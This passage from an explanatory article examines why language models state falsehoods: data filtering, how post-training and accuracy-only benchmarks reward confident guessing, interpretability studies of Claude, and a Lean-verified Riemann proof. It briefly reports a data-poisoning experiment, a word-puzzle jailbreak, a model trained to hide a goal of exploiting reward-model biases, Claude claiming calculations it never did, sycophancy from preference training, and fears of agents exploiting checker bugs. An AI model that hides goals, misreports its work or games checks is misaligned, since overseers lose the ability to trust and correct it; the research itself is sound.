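| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| Further training on toxic text | 77% | 96% |
| Further training on labelled text, with a "non-toxic" label on each prompt | 44% | 84% |
| Blocking listed words | 43% | 81% |

Further training on non-toxic text halved the rate for non-toxic prompts, while adding labels and blocking words made little difference. The Codex researchers later proposed similar remedies for code. Developers could remove buggy or insecure programs from the training data, or label programs by quality and ask for high quality when they use the model. The toxicity results favour removal, but they come from a small model already pretrained on unfiltered text. Labels might work better if they were in the training data from the start.

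Small amounts of bad text can do damage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a model's training data. The misinformation made up 0.001% of the data, which in a corpus of a trillion tokens would be 10 million tokens, or roughly a hundred novels. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

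This sets a high standard for filtering. If misinformation made up 0.1% of a corpus and a filter removed 99% of it, 0.001% of the corpus would still be misinformation. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because the experiment simulated what NYU Langone describes as a selective attack, aimed at particular medical topics. Ordinary misinformation is spread over many subjects, often alongside text that contradicts it.

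A filter can also remove too much. A page that corrects a myth usually has to repeat it, so a crude filter might delete the correction along with the myth. And filtering out false statements would not prevent an answer like the one about bromide, because the statement that bromide can replace chloride is true in a text about cleaning products.

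## How much do later training and better tests correct?

Filtering changes which documents a model learns to imitate, but the goal is still imitation. Post-training changes the goal from predicting the next word of a real text to something closer to giving a good answer, though each stage can also reward a confident mistake.

### What each stage rewards

Supervised fine-tuning, the training on example answers, can teach a model to guess. Suppose one example answers "When was Anna Berg born?" with "4 May". The loss rewards that answer in the same way whether or not the model learned the date in pretraining. A model that never saw the date is therefore trained to state something it hasn't learned, rather than to recall a fact. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that fine-tuning on little-known facts may encourage hallucination.

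Training on human preferences favours true answers when the raters know the truth, but a rater who wrongly believes a mushroom is edible may prefer an answer that agrees. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this training can make models more sycophantic, so they adjust their confidence to fit the user's beliefs.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a second model to predict the rankings. Its loss for one pair is

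loss = −ln σ(β × (ln(w/w₀) − ln(r/r₀)))

Here w and r are the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer, and w₀ and r₀ are their probabilities before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes. Suppose the right answer starts at 0.01 and the wrong one at 0.60, and training lowers them to 0.005 and 0.03. The right answer is now half as likely. With β at 0.1, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.58, because the wrong answer's probability fell by a factor of 20. Liu and colleagues warn of this problem for facts that a model barely knows.

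Reinforcement learning on checked results rewards correctness more directly. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) describes a set-up in which the reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known solution. A lucky guess or faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer therefore earns the full reward, while "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Developers can also train a model to abstain when the probability of its answer is low. Liu and colleagues object that such models can become "lazy" and decline questions they could have answered, and that abstention hides a gap in knowledge without filling it. That is true, but "I don't know" is much safer than a guess for someone deciding whether to eat an unidentified mushroom.

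### Effects on calibration

Several papers from 2026 agree that base models are fairly well calibrated and that post-training tends to make them overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) and *BaseCal* (2026) both attribute the overconfidence to instruction fine-tuning as well as human feedback. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. The chat format may be part of the cause. The same paper cites a finding that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it.

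Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, offer an explanation based on what each method optimises. Suppose 60% of a group of mushrooms are poisonous and a model can't tell which. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.6. If the model is instead rewarded with one point for each correct answer, answering "poisonous" 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question on average, while always answering "poisonous" earns 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability towards 1, although the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

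To test this, Xie and colleagues further trained Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same data from seven test collections. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the options. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

| Version of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
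| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. A group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 0.2. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is useless for spotting errors.

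Supervised fine-tuning clearly helped. Xie and colleagues say in their summary that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but calibration error fell slightly under both, and only DPO lowered the ranking score. They attribute the smaller errors to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without improving the confidence estimates themselves. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can repair calibration but is weaker evidence about what damaged it. The fine-tuning data also came from the same seven collections and included practice at judging answers, which probably made the improvement look larger.

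Fine-tuning does not guarantee good calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 ways of measuring confidence across six models and three datasets, and found that calibration varied widely both before and after fine-tuning. A single extra pass through the training data could make a confidence measure considerably worse. The choice of training examples also affects accuracy. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the published solutions to a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training it on its own correct solutions instead raised accuracy to 94.6%.

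Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and make that part of the reward. The Brier score, a common choice, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time and always claims 90%, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it always claims 60%, the penalty is 0.24, the lowest it can get without becoming more accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small Qwen and Gemma models. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration.

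Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model produces. If a model nearly always claims to be 95% sure, it rarely says 40%, so training has few chances to reinforce 40% even when that would earn a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence stayed bunched around the same values throughout training, even with a calibration reward. The paper proposes first fine-tuning the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. When the answer in an example is wrong, the model learns only to state low confidence, so that it doesn't also learn to imitate the mistake.

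### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Liu and colleagues argue that post-training comes too late to add much knowledge. They blame imbalanced training text. If brand A's red shoes appear in the training text a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones, a model may learn to follow "shoes are" with "red", whatever the brand.

PretrainRL continues the training of a base model. For each kind of question, it collects the 20 answers that the model is most likely to give. It pairs the right answer to each question with five wrong ones from this list, then trains the model with the DPO loss and the ordinary next-token loss combined. The DPO loss makes the wrong answers less likely, and the next-token loss keeps the right answer from becoming less likely too.

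Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 13% to 38% on PopQA, a collection with many questions about obscure subjects. Next-token training alone raised it to 30%, while DPO alone lowered it to 10%. The accuracy of the model with 14 billion weights rose from 19% to 63%.

Liu and colleagues appear to have trained and tested on the same questions. If so, the gains measure how well the models memorised those facts and are weak evidence of truthfulness about others. The method also needs the right answer to every training question, so it can't teach a model a birthday that is missing from its data. Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in other abilities, but the 4-billion-weight model lost nearly six points on hard reasoning tasks and almost three on school mathematics. It gained about three on harder mathematics problems.

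### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Good calibration doesn't prevent false answers. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. To avoid stating falsehoods, a model also has to decline to answer when its confidence is low, and most tests discourage that.

A test that measures accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing has the higher expected score under any right-or-wrong scoring that gives abstention no credit, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

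A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p − L × (1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only above | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
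| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns zero, the threshold is again 75%.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift, and even a penalty of 9 seems low for a wrong answer about whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat.

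Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests used by influential leaderboards and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. That test, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and which version of a model to release.

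Accuracy alone can be misleading when comparing models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. With one point for each right answer and a one-point penalty for each error, o4-mini would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When both models were told that only right answers counted and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the ordinary test therefore came from declining questions rather than from having less knowledge.

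### An experiment with stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests include the scoring rule in each question, as human exams often do, and call this an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

They tested the idea on the SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

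The table compares results with and without this consistency check. The first two columns of results are for questions with no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right answers, no rule | Wrong answers, no rule | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
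| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, 3 or 9, the check improved all four models' scores.

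It also helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero. In that case, the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain, so the result doesn't mean that abstaining can raise accuracy.

Stating the rule affected the models even without the check. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, and Claude's accuracy went from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess. But without the check, all four still scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

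The consistency check works best on guesses that change from one attempt to the next, such as the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. It can't catch a mistake the model repeats, such as a common myth. It also takes three requests to the model instead of one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident an answer has to be. Their experiment used finished models, so it didn't test whether training for such scores would make a model more reliable in ordinary conversation.

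### Current results on AA-Omniscience

Some public tests already penalise errors. One is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 3,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which the models had no search tools and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

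The test reports three main measures:

| Measure | Definition | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Correct answers as a share of all questions | 79% |
| Net score | Correct minus incorrect answers, per 100 questions | 67 |
| Hallucination rate | Incorrect answers as a share of all responses that were not correct | About 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2, at its "Max" setting, leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that it declined or got partly right the other 9%. Errors therefore made up over half of the 21% of responses that were not correct, which gives a hallucination rate between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding.

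Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. When it didn't give the correct answer, it almost always declined or was partly right. This matters to a user who can look up whatever the model doesn't know, but the rate doesn't measure how often the model is useful. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

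Which kind of model is better depends on how serious a wrong answer is. An imaginary model with 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4% would give two wrong answers per 100 questions. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the imaginary model 48. If a wrong answer loses three points, they score 43 and 44. If it loses nine, they score −29 and 32.

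The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Out of every 100 questions, Fable got 12 wrong and declined or got partly right another nine. If it learned the answers to five of those nine and still got the same 12 wrong, its accuracy would rise to 84%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%, because the 12 errors would be a share of 16 questions instead of 21. A comparison of two models' hallucination rates should therefore include their accuracy.

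Scores from the first version of the test are not comparable with these. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has half as many questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, added new ones and changed the model that grades the answers. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 shows great progress but does not measure its size.

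The test now counts towards the company's overall ranking of models, with accuracy weighted at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5%. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues recommend, because errors now lower a headline score that developers care about.

### Search and outside checks

A model with a search tool can read a fact instead of recalling it. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 4B answered 54% of trivia questions correctly from memory and 73% with up to five retrieved documents. More than a quarter of its answers were still not right, partly because the documents don't always contain enough information.

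A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the original test, gives the example of a question in which "MCP" clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

Searching takes time and money, so a system may search only when the model is unsure. Xie and colleagues built one in which the model first answers without searching. If its confidence is below a threshold, the system retrieves documents, has the model answer again and keeps the answer with the higher confidence. With the fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, the system searched on 58% of questions and got 95% of the improvement from searching on every question.

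The original model was much harder to control because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it searched for only from 25% to 31%, while the fine-tuned version's share rose from under 2% to over 83%. A poorly calibrated model will skip searches it needs when it is confident in a wrong answer.

Search can also bring false text into the prompt. The invented disease bixonimania and the altered hospital notes show that models may accept a false claim from a document that looks respectable. For some questions, no reliable source exists. Kalai and colleagues expect some questions to remain unanswerable, so models will still need to abstain at times, even with better search.

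A separate checker can compare a finished answer with its sources. Artificial Analysis does this in a test of 120 legal tasks that it runs with Harvey, a company that makes legal software. One model lists possible false statements and misquotations in a document, and a second model checks each one against the case files. A document with even one serious hallucination gets no credit. The check catches invented facts about a case but doesn't cover citations of statutes or earlier judgments, which a lawyer would still have to verify.

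Language models used as graders also make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. If developers use the same graders to provide rewards in training, a model can learn to write long, convincing errors. A program that compares a number with a known solution is less likely to accept a wrong answer, but most questions that people ask a chatbot have no stored solution to compare against.

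## Is a model trained to predict text only an autocomplete?

People who distrust language models often call them sophisticated autocomplete, after the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes this view as the conventional wisdom "in at least some quarters". The label combines three claims: that a model outputs one token at a time, that its developers trained it to predict text, and that it has no knowledge or plan beyond the next word. The first is true of left-to-right models and the second is true of pretraining, but the third doesn't follow from them, because a model trained to predict text one token at a time could still plan ahead.

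A language model outputs one token at a time, but its probabilities for the next token can depend on anything the network computes from the text so far, including how the sentence might end. Similarly, a chess program outputs one move at a time but may examine millions of positions before choosing it.

The training objective also doesn't specify how a model should make its predictions, because cross-entropy loss scores only the predictions themselves. A model could memorise the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. But there are about a hundred billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training text contains, so a model that reliably predicts the answers to such sums must have learned some way of adding. Experiments are needed to find out whether models learn comparable methods for the other things people write about.

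### The sceptical case

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define form as the visible words, and meaning as the link between those words and what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has never seen any of the things they write about. When the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice.

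By this argument, a model that has read a thousand descriptions of death caps still has no connection to an actual mushroom. The argument covers only training on text, and many current assistants also process images and learn from feedback. It also depends partly on a definition, because no number of good answers would prove that a model has the link Bender and Koller require. Their prediction that the octopus would fail to handle an unfamiliar request is easier to test.

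A second criticism is that language models are indifferent to truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. Some philosophers apply the word to everything ChatGPT writes, including its correct answers, because the same process produces correct and incorrect answers. They object to "hallucination" because it suggests that the system tries to perceive the world and fails, whereas they think its purpose is to produce convincing text. The pretraining loss gives this criticism some support because it has no term for truth.

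Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, partly accepts this view. A model can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, which Fisher counts as bullshit. But a model with appropriate guardrails doesn't have to do this, and how prone a model is to bullshit depends on how it works.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that training on text rewards locally coherent passages, whether or not their conclusions follow from their premises.

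### Why good prediction can require more

The opposing view is that predicting text very well requires a model to work out things that the text only implies. In the LessWrong discussion *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a researcher on an Anthropic study gives an example. When asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it needs some information about the word that follows.

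Suppose 90% of documents answer this question with "An astronomer" and 10% with "A stargazer". A model that computes the likely noun first gives "An" a probability of 0.9, and its average loss on the article is 0.33. A model that relies only on "a" being much more common than "an" might give "An" 0.15, for an average loss of 1.72. Training therefore favours identifying the noun early, even though the loss at this step depends only on the article. The example doesn't show that any model looks ahead, because a model could also have memorised that "An" follows this particular question.

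Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) looked for such computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained 30 million "features" to stand in for the neurons. Many of these respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas or a rabbit. The researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to an answer. They then suppressed or added features in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

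For the sum 36 + 59, one group of features gave an estimate of about 92, and another gave the last digit, 5. Together they produced 95. A feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next item was the year. Other features carried information about when the journal was founded, and 1959 plus 36 gives 1995, the year the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

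Changing an addition feature affected the model's prediction, which should not have happened if the model had memorised the year of this one reference. To predict a digit, it used a numerical relationship between the journal's age and its volume number that the text never states. That is more than phone autocomplete does, but it doesn't settle whether the model grasps meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

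### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The second line ended in "starving rabbit". The researchers had set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes. They expected it to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then look for a suitable word at the end.

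When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. They repeated the test on 25 other poems, adding "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases.

The model still wrote one token at a time, but the word it had planned seven places ahead also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. Changing the features had an effect only when done at the line break, so later steps apparently used information stored at that position.

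This refutes the claim that language models never plan beyond the next word, but how often they do so is much less certain. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their substitute model missed some. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes. A line of verse is also very short, so the result is little evidence about whether models plan whole documents.

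### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

The same study examined what determines whether an assistant answers a question. Without the usual conversation format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The model had no information about anyone with that name, but a sport is the likely continuation, as a date is for Anna Berg's birthday. Asked the same thing as a question in a conversation, the model responded with an apology for being unable to find a record of him.

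Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in conversations. Unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport for him, sometimes chess.

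This mechanism can fail because the model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the nanoGPT teaching program, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It said it couldn't confidently name a paper when asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline the question about him too.

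The familiarity signal is therefore useful but indirect, because a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. For example, it might recognise *Amanita*, a group of mushrooms that includes both the death cap and an edible species, and answer a question about a member it knows nothing about. The circuit also explains only part of the behaviour. Activating the "unknown name" features alone did not stop the model from answering about Michael Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect.

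### What a model represents but does not say

A model's answer can depend on information that the answer doesn't contain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Texas were active in the model's intermediate steps, and when researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

In a more practical example, the prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". Neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the model's features for it were active. When researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

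The model's explanation of its own work can differ from what the tracing shows. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school, and did not mention the separate estimate. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations but had to develop its own way of adding.

In another test, Claude had to work with the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. It sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation. Anthropic calls this "bullshitting", using Frankfurt's word. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers did find the intermediate step inside the model. Because Claude worked out one answer and made up the other, the results favour Fisher's position over a verdict on language models in general.

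A model can also contain information that doesn't change its output in time. In one test, a word puzzle tricked Claude into starting to answer a dangerous request. The researchers found that features favouring grammar and consistency made Claude continue the sentence after it had detected the danger, and it refused only once the sentence was complete. Anthropic also trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the models that score answers during training. This version tended not to reveal the goal when asked directly, but researchers found features for the goal inside the model.

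None of this shows that a model represents a particular claim as true. A preeclampsia feature might mean only that the topic is relevant. Asking the model about the claim separately gives firmer evidence than probes like Sadiekh and colleagues'. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false justifications, and in Hu and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often knew the fact that ruled out its answer. These results are evidence that a model can make a statement despite having the information to correct it.

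### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He discovered the proof working with Claude. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

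Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude could not have copied a proof from its training text. A document on the subject would most likely have described it as unsolved. The result shows that a system that began by predicting text can do more than repeat familiar passages. It doesn't show that pretraining alone is enough, because Claude also went through post-training and Alpöge contributed to the work.

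The proof checker, Lean, settled whether the result was right. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, which is far stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Even one mistake in every 10,000 lines would leave 1,700 in a proof of this length, and a single one could make it worthless. Lean rejects an invalid step however plausible it looks, so later steps can't build on it.

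A checker can't determine whether a proof is of the theorem people care about. Changing one symbol might turn a famous conjecture into an easy exercise, and Lean would accept a valid proof of the exercise. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, addressed this problem. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and the communities certified the proof as correct.

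A proof could also assume what it is supposed to show. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude Code to run the checks, but the checking programs produced the results.

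Those programs can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs discovered in Lean's core and in other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner, a Lean developer, had not seen one try without being told to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. The Riemann proof passed them all, including Breitner's own formally verified checker, con-leche.

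The example answers Mohsin and colleagues' complaint better than it answers Bender and Koller's. Claude produced a very long series of conclusions that follow from their premises. But a Lean proof is valid because of its form alone, so a sceptic can accept the result and still deny that Claude connects words to the world. Whether a mushroom in someone's hand is edible depends on the mushroom, so no program can establish that it is edible by checking a sentence that says so.

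### What a low loss guarantees

Some theorems about language models hold for every computer program and have no special connection to text prediction. Mohsin and colleagues, for example, start from Alan Turing's result that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. They use it to prove that any model must answer infinitely many such questions wrongly. The proof assumes that the model always answers yes or no, so it doesn't apply to a model that can say "I don't know."

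Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, asks what follows from predicting text well. Wang calls a token plausible in a given context if it has any chance of coming next in real text. The prediction error, ε, is the amount by which a model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Under certain assumptions, when the model writes its own text,

share of plausible tokens ≥ 1 − C × ε

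C allows for the difference between the model's own writing and its training text. If no context is more than twice as common in the model's writing as in real text, C is 2, and with an error of 0.01, at least 98% of the tokens are plausible.

A model whose average loss is close to the minimum can't give much probability to tokens that never occur in a given context, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did occur. Suppose a model gives 5% of its probability to tokens that never occur in a certain context. Only 95% is left for those that do, so its average loss there is at least −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051 above the minimum.

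But "poisonous", "edible" and "brown" all occur after "This mushroom is", so all three are plausible, whatever the mushroom. A model that wrote "edible" about a death cap would score no worse on Wang's measure if real documents sometimes contain the same error. The theorem limits how often a model writes something that no document would contain at that point, so it guarantees something about fluency and fit, but not about whether the text is true.

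Even this guarantee is idealised, because it assumes that each context has a limited number of plausible tokens, none of them very rare. Real text has a long tail of unusual continuations. The guarantee also assumes that the model never reaches a context that real text could not contain. But softmax gives every token some probability, so a real model can write a token that could not occur there and then continue from the resulting context. The bound is therefore best treated as an approximation for models that rarely make such errors.

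Wang also proves that accurate prediction makes tokens' vectors reflect how similar their contexts are. If the model predicted without error, two tokens that always occurred in the same contexts would get the same vector. "Poisonous" and "edible" get different vectors only because their contexts are not identical. Bender and Koller would expect much the same from training on form. Wang notes that the result is unreliable for rare tokens.

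Pretraining narrows the choice of next token to words that fit, and post-training can build on this. A reward for accuracy, for example, could favour "poisonous" over "edible" where both are plausible. In Wang's simplified version of post-training, developers reward good tokens and penalise departures from the pretrained model. The worst-case shortfall in reward then grows with the logarithm of the number of plausible tokens rather than of the whole vocabulary. That logarithm is 2.3 for ten plausible tokens, compared with 12.5 for a vocabulary of 262,000.

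For this step, Wang assumes that every plausible token deserves at least as much reward as every implausible one. That is reasonable if the aim is good prose, but it can fail when safety matters. For example, "edible" is a more plausible continuation of "This death cap is" than "Tuesday", but it is much more dangerous because a reader might believe it and eat the poisonous mushroom.
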